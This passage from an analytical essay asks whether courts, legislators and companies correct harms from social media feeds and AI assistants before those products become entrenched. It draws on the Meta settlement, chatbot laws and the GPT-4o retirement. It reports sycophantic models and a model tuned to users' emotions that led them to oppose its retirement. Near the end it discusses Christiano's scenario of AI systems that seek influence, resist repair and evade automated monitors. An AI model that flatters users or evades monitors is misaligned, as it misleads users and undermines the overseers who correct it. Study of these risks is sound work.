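This arrangement makes sense because a teenager locked out of Instagram at midnight can open TikTok. But it also lets companies outside the settlement help decide how strict it is and how long it lasts. EFF points out that it gives the states an incentive to push the rest of the industry to adopt age checks. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (Bond, 2026), notes that industry rules usually come from Congress or an agency, with safeguards for constitutional rights that a private agreement lacks.

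### Less time on the same feed

The settlement mostly limits when and how long minors use the apps, and does little to change what the ranking optimizes. Meta must offer teenagers a chronological feed of the accounts they follow, but engagement ranking remains the default. It must make the offer to new teenage users within 10 days, repeat it every 90 days unless they turn the reminders off, and display both answers with equal prominence. In the Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?*, Christian Sandvig, who studies the ethics of information technology, says he thinks nobody would use the option. That may be too pessimistic, because a repeated question is harder to miss than a buried setting, but people usually keep the default. New York's law on feeds for children makes the non-personalized feed the default unless a parent consents to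 a personalized one.

One clause in the settlement does affect ranking. It requires Meta to interrupt repeated exposure to what the settlement calls "sensitive aggregate content", a term Zweifel-Keegan highlights in *A view from DC*. The term covers topics such as dieting and fitness that are harmless in a single post but can hurt a teenager who sees little else. The clause places an external limit on engagement ranking for certain subjects, and it addresses a diffuse harm. The formula still optimizes for engagement on all other subjects.

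Other critics wanted more. Jennifer King of Stanford notes that infinite scroll remains. 5Rights Foundation objects in *Meta settles in landmark child safety trial* that the deal relies on access restrictions and optional features and leaves the engagement-driven design in place. Arturo Béjar, the former Meta child safety leader who testified at the trial, wants Meta held to results, with an outside party measuring how much harm young people experience. That obligation would go further than a list of features, because if the measured harm stayed high, Meta would have to look for the cause throughout its system, including the ranking.

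American legislators might have trouble going as far as Meta did. Courts blocked Virginia's one-hour daily limit and a California rule on like counts on First Amendment grounds. The settlement avoids that objection because Meta agreed to it, but a law on what a feed may put first would face it more directly. In 2024 the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's selection of posts can be protected expression, but it left open how far this applies to a feed that ranks posts only by users' behavior. Engagement ranking might therefore be easier to regulate than an editor's choices, though no court has settled the point.

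### Why one verdict says little about the next

More than 3,000 lawsuits over social media addiction are pending together in California's state courts, and more than 3,000 others in federal court. The courts can't try them all, so judges pick a few as bellwethers, or test cases. The law professor Eric Goldman explains in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) that these trials should show whether similar claims are likely to succeed and what each one is worth.

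Only K.G.M.'s test case has produced a verdict. In July, TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled the next test case, and the plaintiff dropped her case against Meta. All four companies settled with two more teenagers in the fall, with Snap settling on the morning opening statements were due. The terms are confidential.

We can't tell from one verdict how often juries would side with plaintiffs. Even if they did so in only 30 percent of such cases, K.G.M. would have had a 30 percent chance of winning the first. The settlements don't show this either, because to avoid a small risk of an enormous award or the release of embarrassing documents, a company may settle a case it would probably win. And because the companies choose which cases to settle, those that reach a jury won't be a fair sample. Gregory Dickinson, another law professor, thinks the companies have decent defenses, particularly on causation,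 but that jurors may not be receptive to a subtle argument from an unpopular defendant.

Settling before trial also keeps evidence out of public view. The 2026 trials made thousands of internal documents public. In Oakland, Béjar testified that Meta had surveyed how often users met bullying, self-harm and violence, but had published other figures that gave a false impression of safety. Meta's agreement with the states also doesn't set a precedent or a standard of care. A June ruling by Gonzalez Rogers is more useful to later plaintiffs. She rejected Meta's attempt to end the states' case before trial and found real disputes about deception and harmful design for a jury to decide.

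### The first rules for chatbots

Section 230 protects assistants much less than it protects feeds, because an assistant's answers come from the company's own model. Courts haven't settled when this reasoning applies, for example whether it covers an assistant quoting a website, but plaintiffs have had some early success. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's suit over her son's suicide proceed against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, on the theory that its app was a product. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the case.

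State legislatures began with disclosure and suicide prevention. New York's first law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to remind users that they are not talking to a person and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The state attorney general enforces it. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and adds rules for users the operator knows are minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for damages and for a court order to stop it. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Both laws are binding and enforceable, but they give outsiders little evidence and barely regulate how the product works.

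The laws of 2026 go further. On September 10 Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that SB 1119 sets time limits for minors, requires safety plans, and makes operators alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies can be liable if they fail to act. Legislation that Newsom signed that month also requires developers to publish yearly assessments of the risks to children and submit their products to independent audits. OpenAI supported SB 1119, which suggests that it found the law acceptable and perhaps that it had expected something worse.

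New York followed on October 28 with a law that bans about a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) lists several of these, including suggesting that the chatbot is a real person with emotions, encouraging secrecy, and using flattery. According to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026), the law also prohibits building emotional dependency, the civil penalty is up to $25,000, and the public will be able to file complaints on a state website. The attorney general can also seek to have a chatbot shut down and its data destroyed. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

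States are also using older laws. On October 14, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, each in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that the same approach had just won $942 million from Meta in New Mexico. The coalition is smaller than the group of 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023, and seven of its eight members are Republicans. OpenAI says it has parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users that many competitors lack.

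### Federal inquiries and promises

The federal government has mostly asked companies for information and promises. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, among them OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test their companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The companies must answer, which gives the commission good access to evidence, but the inquiry does not require them to change anything. It may also be slow. The commission began a similar study of social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

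The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is weaker on the first test because its commitments are voluntary. A company that breaks them mainly risks embarrassment, whereas Meta would have to answer to a court if it ignored the settlement. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The auditors could substantially improve access if they are allowed to examine how a company chooses its reward signals and if someone outside the company reads their reports.

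Congress has passed little, and bills on children's online safety have repeatedly failed despite support from both parties. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) describes the states as acting where Congress has not.

### What the rules say about optimization

Nearly all these rules address a specific danger, such as suicide or sexual content, and most protect only minors. They could have made a great difference to Adam Raine, but they would not have stopped OpenAI from releasing the flattering GPT-4o update to adults in April 2025. None of the American laws specifies which reward signals a company may train on or what an A/B test has to measure.

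New York's ban on flattery comes closest, because training on users' approval tends to produce flattery. A company that rewards a model for thumbs-up ratings now risks a lawsuit if the model flatters a child in New York. The ban's effect will depend partly on whether companies can easily make one model flatter adults but not children. If they can't, they may reduce flattery for everyone. But OpenAI has offered a separate ChatGPT for Teens since August 2026, so it may be able to comply by changing only that product.

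The ban will also be hard to apply. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins. Telling a child that her essay has a strong opening could be flattery or good teaching, depending on the essay. A rule about which words a chatbot may use is also easier to challenge under the First Amendment than a limit on hours.

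Adults have to rely mainly on the states' lawsuits. The eight attorneys general allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The allegation concerns what ChatGPT is optimized for, and it isn't limited to children. The states want court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works. If a judge granted one on this point, it could be the first outside limit on what an assistant is optimized for.

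Consumer protection law may not get the states that far, because much of it is about deception. Suppose OpenAI put a prominent notice in ChatGPT warning users that the model tends to agree with them and that they should discount its praise. The states would find it harder to show that the company had misled anyone, but the model would be as agreeable as before. The design-defect theory that worked for K.G.M. has less of this weakness, though it requires a plaintiff who can show an injury.

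European law has one rule that applies to adults and to the effects of a system. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An assistant trained to exploit gullible users, like the model in Williams's experiment, might fall under this ban. Ordinary flattery probably doesn't, since the company can say it was trying to please its users and the harm from any one conversation is small.

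The EU's new product liability rules may be more practical. They treat software as a product, count medically recognized psychological harm as damage, and let courts order companies to disclose evidence. They cover products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Like American injury suits, they will mostly help people who can point to an acute harm.

### From mass use to legal limits

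The table counts time from when each product reached 100 million users. For ChatGPT, that date is an outside estimate. The table covers the United States and the EU, and leaves out rules on illegal posts and on privacy. Privacy regulators acted early on both products. Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month in spring 2023, until OpenAI added age checks and clearer privacy information.

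| Step | Feeds | Delay | Assistants | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million users | Facebook, August 2008 | | ChatGPT, January 2023 | |
| First binding rule on design | EU duties for the largest platforms, August 2023 | 15 years | EU ban on manipulative AI, February 2025 | 2 years |
| First design change forced by legislation | Feed without profiling in the EU, August 2023 | 15 years | Reminders and suicide procedures in New York, November 2025 | Just under 3 years |
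| First jury verdict on harm to young users | New Mexico and Los Angeles, March 2026 | 17½ years | None by early December 2026 | Almost 4 years so far |
| First design change forced by a court | New Mexico, August 2026 | 18 years | None by early December 2026 | Almost 4 years so far |

Legislation took about twelve years less to reach assistants than to reach feeds. Starting the count for feeds later would shrink that gap but not close it. Sandvig recalls that Facebook introduced the like button in 2009 and that by 2013 academics, himself included, were writing about how it could harm adolescents. Even if the count starts in 2013, the EU's duties took ten years.

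The law reached assistants quickly partly by luck. The European Commission proposed its ban on manipulative AI in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT existed, so the two-year delay is weak evidence of how quickly lawmakers respond to assistants. The state laws are better evidence, because legislators wrote them with chatbots and particular deaths in mind. But the first of them required reminders and crisis procedures, which are much easier to write into a statute than a change to what a model learns.

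### What carries over to assistants

People who sue over chatbots start with legal theories that lawyers spent years developing against Meta, and some of the same lawyers are involved. Meetali Jain, who directs Tech Justice Law, criticized the Meta settlement for relying on parents, and her organization also represents Mathias Habib's family against OpenAI. Legislators have templates too, and New York went from disclosure rules to a ban on flattery within a year. King thinks AI developers should take the settlement as a warning that they are "not going to have 5-7 years" to delay on children's safety. Leah Plunkett of Harvard Law School expects AI companies that copy the old approach to eventually owe trillions instead of billions.

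President Trump, however, has warned states not to regulate AI, Levy reports. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override them. Congress may not pass one, since the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws. The order also exempts child safety from the federal law it proposes. If that exemption survived, the rules on minors, which are already the most developed, would stand, while any state rule on how companies optimize assistants for adults would be at risk.

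Court cases are also slow. The states' case against Meta took two years and ten months from complaint to settlement. If the suits against OpenAI take as long, they will end in about August 2029, after many more updates to ChatGPT. By then, an order that named a feature of the 2026 model might describe something that no longer exists. An order requiring results of the kind Béjar wants from Meta would be more likely to still apply.

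Rules written for feeds also fit assistants badly. A two-hour limit makes sense for an app that people scroll through, but ten minutes of bad advice about seizure medicine can kill someone. A chronological feed has no equivalent in a conversation. In case teenagers move to a new app, the Meta settlement includes a test for which newcomers would have to accept the same limits before the rest of the deal took effect, but the test excludes products whose main function is an AI chatbot.

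## Whether correction comes before assistants become hard to change

The states' lawsuits against OpenAI may last until about August 2029, almost seven years after ChatGPT appeared. By then, the features the states object to may have become very hard to remove. Premise 3 of the hopeful argument is that correction comes before this happens.

People can depend on a product without depending on its harmful features. An accounting firm that could no longer work without its assistant might still want the assistant to stop agreeing with everything the staff wrote. A harmful feature becomes entrenched when people would fight or pay to keep it, or when removing it would break something they need.

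### What makes a feature hard to change

Network effects were a large part of why social media feeds became hard to change. People stayed where their friends were, so Facebook could keep an unpopular feature and lose few users. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that social media apps need network effects to be useful, while ChatGPT was useful from the first day. Assistants can still become entrenched in other ways.

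| Source of entrenchment | Feeds | Assistants |
|---|---|---|
| User attachment | Mostly to friends and creators | Often to the assistant's manner |
| Lost skills | Few | Whatever people stop practicing because the assistant does it |
| Stored memories | Viewing history | Past chats, files and notes about the user |
| Work and government | Publishers and advertisers adapt to the ranking | Firms and agencies build procedures around a model |
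| Revenue | Advertising | Subscriptions, business contracts and advertising |
| Political influence | Lobbying by a few rich companies | Lobbying, and governments' wish to lead in AI |

The two products probably differ most in how attached users are to them. When Facebook stopped rewarding angry reactions, users stayed as active as before, and few could have known that anything had changed. But a company that makes its assistant less flattering changes what some people like about it.

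The number of people skilled at a task can fall before AI takes it over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". Students and employers who expect AI to soon take over a job have less reason to train for it, and the resulting shortage of trained people makes AI more necessary. The shortage makes it hard to give up assistants, but not to replace a bad assistant with a better one. It also slows correction because fewer people can recognize a wrong answer.

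Stored memories make it harder to leave an AI assistant. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, cites an argument that people who can't take their data with them have less bargaining power when a service changes. A right to move data should help users of assistants more than it helped users of social media feeds. People who exported their photos from Facebook couldn't bring their friends with them, but exported memories might be most of what a new assistant needs.

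A company has a financial reason to protect a feature only if the feature brings in money, and ChatGPT now brings in much more than it did in 2024. The analytics firm Appfigures, which Wu cites, estimated ChatGPT's mobile revenue after store fees at $20.3 million in May 2024, a record at the time. By early December 2026, ChatGPT's ads alone were bringing in about $250 million a month. The two figures cover different kinds of income, but they show how much more OpenAI could now lose from an unpopular change.

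Feed companies lobbied too. Kulveit and colleagues add that states compete in AI for economic and strategic reasons. An AI company can therefore argue more convincingly than a feed company could that regulation would help a rival country.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI's attempt to retire GPT-4o is the best available test of user attachment. The model had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. By OpenAI's measure, GPT-5 was much less sycophantic.

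Many users were upset. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Three days after the launch, Altman said the company would bring the model back. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that it did so for paying customers. In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), Altman called the sudden removal a mistake and wrote that attachment to AI models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology.

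User complaints had pushed Facebook to suppress clickbait, but in this case they pushed a company to restore a more sycophantic model. User pressure could therefore either help or hinder the correction of assistants.

Two studies of the protest give a rough idea of what people wanted. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English #keep4o posts from nine days that August, written by only 381 accounts. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, and 13 percent described relying on it for work or similar tasks. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts and comments from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78 percent of the Japanese ones and 38 percent of the English ones. Neither study can show how common attachment was among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, because people who post about losing a model are unusually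 likely to miss it.

Lai also found that people who said OpenAI had taken away their choice tended to frame the protest as a matter of rights. This is a correlation in what people wrote, but it suggests that some of the resistance was to how OpenAI made the change. Keeping both models available for a few months might have prevented much of that resistance.

In September 2025, while GPT-4o was still available, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, regardless of which model the user had picked. The protesters objected to this too, but it let the company limit harm to people in distress without taking GPT-4o away from everyone else.

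In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported new protests by users, but this time the company went ahead, after users' attachment to the model had delayed the retirement by 190 days.

OpenAI's 0.1 percent figure understates the size of the attached group because it covers all users, while only paying customers could choose the restored model. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in twenty could choose GPT-4o. Then 2 percent of those users were choosing it. The group was still too small to stop OpenAI, despite how much it wrote. Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from the eight months to March 2026.

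Retiring a model also may not remove what people liked about it. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Most of the safety gains seem to have survived in GPT-5.1, but a company that carries over the most popular traits of each old model could also carry over a harmful one. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who warned that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Training a model on users' approval may therefore create a fault and also lead users to defend it.

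OpenAI gave organizations more time than individuals to move off GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers kept the model for another seven weeks in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes similar temporary access for organizations whose workflows rely on older models. Integration into work slowed the change by only weeks, though OpenAI was moving these customers to another of its own models, not a competitor's.

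### Switching between assistants

ChatGPT grew from about 800 million weekly users in late 2025 to more than 1.2 billion in October 2026. A user base of that size doesn't show that people are stuck, since they may stay because they are satisfied.

There is little evidence on how readily people switch assistants. Some subscribers canceled in August 2025, and one protester in Lai's sample wrote that it might be time to get used to Gemini. But cancellations don't show how many people moved to a competitor, and someone who wanted GPT-4o had little reason to move, since the model belonged to OpenAI. Wu argues that another model is a real alternative only if users can bring their established ways of working to it. A better test would be to follow people for a year after a rival's assistant became clearly better for their purposes and see who moved.

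Easy switching would help correct harms that users dislike. If an assistant starts inventing facts, people can leave, so the company has to fix it. But easy switching would hinder the correction of harms that users enjoy, because a company that makes its assistant less flattering could lose customers to one that doesn't. Network effects gave Facebook some protection from this. It could show people less of what they clicked on and still keep most of them, because their friends were there. An assistant company has less of that protection, so it may need rules that also bind its competitors.

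### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem common to new technologies. A technology is easy to change while it is young, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

AI assistants fit the early part of this description fairly well. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that the spread of AI companions and the effects of sycophancy on users' mental health surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many people had predicted had not happened. A regulator who acted on the predictions of 2023 might have prepared for the wrong danger. Researchers already knew that models flatter people, but not necessarily what months of flattery might do to someone who is already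 unwell.

Naito makes an argument close to the later part of the dilemma. Once people treat a model as a companion, they experience a safety update as losing that companion, so the company and its regulators have only a limited time to act. Naito recommends measuring attachment before and during a model's release, and letting old and new versions overlap. But 48 hours of posts can't show how long the chance to act is lost. GPT-4o's retirement the following February suggests that the chance can return once users have a substitute they accept.

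Collingridge thought control was still possible despite the dilemma, and he advised choosing technologies that people can easily change after they discover a mistake. For assistants, that would mean keeping older versions ready to restore, letting users export the memories an assistant has stored, and writing government contracts so that an agency can replace one company's model with another's.

### Four steps and a deadline

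Corrective feedback succeeds in time if

time to notice + time to trace + time to decide + time to repair < time to entrenchment

with all the times counted from when the harm begins. The sum is too pessimistic when steps overlap. OpenAI, for example, rolled back the flattering update of April 2025 before it had traced the cause.

Every number in the table below is an assumption. In the acute case, an update suddenly makes an assistant recommend dangerous doses of a common drug. In the diffuse case, an assistant gradually becomes more likely to side with users in their arguments with other people.

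| | Sudden acute fault | Diffuse drift |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 7 days | 18 months |
| Trace | 3 days | 12 months |
| Decide | 2 days | 12 months |
| Repair | 1 day | 4 months |
| Total | 13 days | 46 months |
| Time to entrenchment | 180 days | 36 months |
| Corrected in time? | Yes, by 167 days | No, by 10 months |

The result for the acute fault is hard to overturn. Even if the fault took 72 days to notice, as the false tip to the Philadelphia police did, the company would still finish the repair with more than three months to spare. The result depends mainly on the company deciding on its own to make the repair. If it refused and the matter went to court for two years and ten months, as the states' case against Meta did, the repair would come far too late.

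Some of the assumptions about the drift have rough precedents. Facebook took about a year to stop rewarding angry reactions after its data scientists had confirmed the harm, and OpenAI took a little over four months to get from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to GPT-5. Tracing the use of the word "goblin" took about four months, and siding with users would be harder to trace. The 18 months assumed for noticing the drift is a guess.

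The result depends on how long entrenchment takes, which is also the least certain number. The result changes from failure to success if entrenchment takes more than 46 months. If it takes 15 months, about as long as GPT-4o had been the default when users forced its return, correction comes too late even if someone notices the drift on the first day, because the other three steps take 28 months. If it takes ten years, correction comes more than six years before entrenchment.

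A company that doesn't correct a harm before its assistant becomes hard to change may still correct it later. GPT-4o looked entrenched in August 2025, but OpenAI removed it from consumers' accounts six months later. Courts forced changes on Meta after feeds had been profitable for well over a decade. Entrenchment makes a change harder, but the change can become easier again. People continue to be harmed in the meantime, and entrenchment can also make the decision take longer, since a company with more to lose will argue for longer.

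### When those who correct rely on the product

Some pessimists expect correction to get harder as AI improves. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made an influential version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use the same trial and error to find out whether voting for Alice would bring about the society Bob wants, because that can't be measured quickly. Christiano argues that machine learning makes us much better at improving what we can measure, so the gap widens between our ability to improve, for example, people's reported satisfaction with life and our ability to improve their lives.

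Christiano expects people to cope with this for a while by noticing problems, improving the proxies and adding restrictions, which is roughly what happened with social media feeds. But as the systems grow more complex, repairing them also comes to depend on trial and error, which itself needs a measurable target. If a company trained one model to catch another's flattery and graded it by how often human reviewers agreed with it, flattery that the reviewers didn't recognize would survive. In Christiano's account, a great many systems pursuing simple goals eventually oppose large attempts at repair, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really are getting richer.

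The later part of the essay, on AI systems that seek influence, warns that if companies are good at fixing small failures, the public may never see a medium-sized one that would provoke a serious response. By this reasoning, the quick rollback of April 2025 could have had a downside, since it ended an embarrassing episode before it could create much pressure for outside rules.

Kulveit and colleagues explain why institutions might lose the ability or the will to correct anything. Governments and companies serve people partly because voters and customers insist on it, and partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States funded mainly by oil need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, every state could be in a similar position. This could happen if each firm and agency adopted AI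 wherever it was cheaper and better, even if no AI system rebelled.

Much of the correction of feeds happened because companies depended on their employees. Facebook needed data scientists to run its feed, and some of them measured the harm, argued with managers and wrote the documents that Frances Haugen later disclosed. A company that used AI agents for most of its data analysis would employ fewer people who could object or go to a newspaper. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that government officials who want to review an AI system's decisions may need another AI system to do it.

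They also argue that one institution can't always make up for the failure of another. If AI takes people's jobs and the state supports them with taxes on AI companies, their income is safe for the moment, but they then rely on a state that no longer depends on them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress. AI has kept improving quickly since Kulveit and colleagues published their paper, so the assumption has held so far. A pause would delay the later stages of the scenario, but it wouldn't restore skills or staff that organizations had already let go. Neither work estimates how many years any of this should take, which is a more serious weakness for anyone trying to compare correction with a deadline.

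### The case that there is time

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building useful products, the first users learning to use them, and the slower changes that organizations and laws have to make, and they argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Two of their examples, given in Prospect, are sepsis-prediction systems that often failed in real hospitals and self-driving cars, which took far longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

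On this view, harm occurs when people use AI, not when a laboratory trains it, so people can intervene at many points. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can predict the social effects of AI well enough to prevent all harm. They recommend resilience, meaning institutions that can react quickly to harms as they appear. If they are right about the pace, institutions will have far longer than the 46 months assumed above.

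Their guide also criticizes the usual evidence of rapid adoption, because access to a product doesn't show how much people use it or what for. Almost a year after ChatGPT got its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on a given day. About 12 percent of American doctors surveyed in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before.

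One of their own examples is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous costs of not modernizing it. An agency that slow would be late to adopt an AI model, but once it had built its procedures around one with a serious flaw, it might keep that model for decades too.

The argument also fits organizations' reliance on assistants much better than individuals' attachment to them. A hospital needs committees, contracts and training before it relies on an assistant, but a lonely person needs only a phone. Users grew attached to GPT-4o within 15 months, without any organization having to change how it worked.

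### What the evidence from 2026 favors

Use of AI assistants has spread quickly, and companies can sometimes move people to more advanced uses quickly too. According to figures from Altman quoted by Willison (2025), daily use of reasoning models rose within days from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers, when GPT-5 began choosing for users whether to reason at length. Having to learn a new capability therefore slows adoption less when the company can make it the default, although 7 percent is still a small share.

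Evidence of deep reliance is much weaker. Sharma and colleagues rarely found severe cases of people handing over their judgment or actions, and Ibrahim's participants spent as much time with other people as before. These results don't rule out reliance that builds up over years, and each conversation may show only a small part of it, but they don't suggest that most users can no longer manage without an assistant.

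The institutions that make corrections are also still working. In 2026, human juries, judges and state legislators imposed or approved more limits on feeds than in the previous decade and wrote new ones for chatbots. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the pessimistic case in which those institutions have already lost their independence, though neither Christiano nor Kulveit's team claimed this would have happened by now.

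Researchers' methods give the pessimists some support. Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify posts protesting the loss of GPT-4o. Naito used a version of GPT-5 to help classify complaints about GPT-5. Anthropic's researchers used Claude to grade Claude. People wrote the categories in all these studies and could check the results, so they remained in control. But researchers already find it convenient to use the AI products they are investigating, as Kulveit and colleagues would predict.

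The pace that Narayanan and Kapoor describe seems right for hospitals and government agencies, where there are probably years to make corrections. It seems too slow for personal use, where some people became attached within months. Better measurements could narrow the disagreement. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, and how common and how deep people's relationships with them are. Increases in these measures would indicate that less time was left for correction, which counts of weekly users can't show.

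### Assistants as investigators

AI could also speed up the steps of correction. A person reading one post a minute would need about 26 working weeks to read Wu's 61,846 posts, and a language model can do it far faster. A family with thousands of pages of chats could ask an assistant to find every mention of medication. Engineers could have AI agents run the same difficult conversation through twenty versions of a model to find where the answers changed. Anthropic has already used Claude to look for sycophancy in real conversations.

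In the drift example, cutting the time to notice from 18 months to 6 would bring the total correction time down to 34 months, just inside the assumed deadline of 36. But if the company spent an extra three months disputing the findings, the correction would be late again. AI can do little to shorten the time a company spends deciding whether to give up something profitable, and it can speed up the optimization loop, so that new faults appear more often.

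Christiano's essay raises a harder problem. An automated system that polices other AI systems is under the same pressures as they are, and a sufficiently capable system could learn to evade it. The check could also fail without any evasion, because a judge trained in the same way as the model it grades may share its faults. Using another company's model as the judge would help if the two companies hadn't trained their models on similar ratings.

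People can also check the model's judgments. Naito also classified all 150 posts by hand, disagreed with the model on 27, and settled each of those personally. Nobody could do that for the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, so human reviewers would have to work from a sample. They should draw it at random from all the transcripts, because reading only the conversations the model flags would reveal its false alarms but not the harms it missed.
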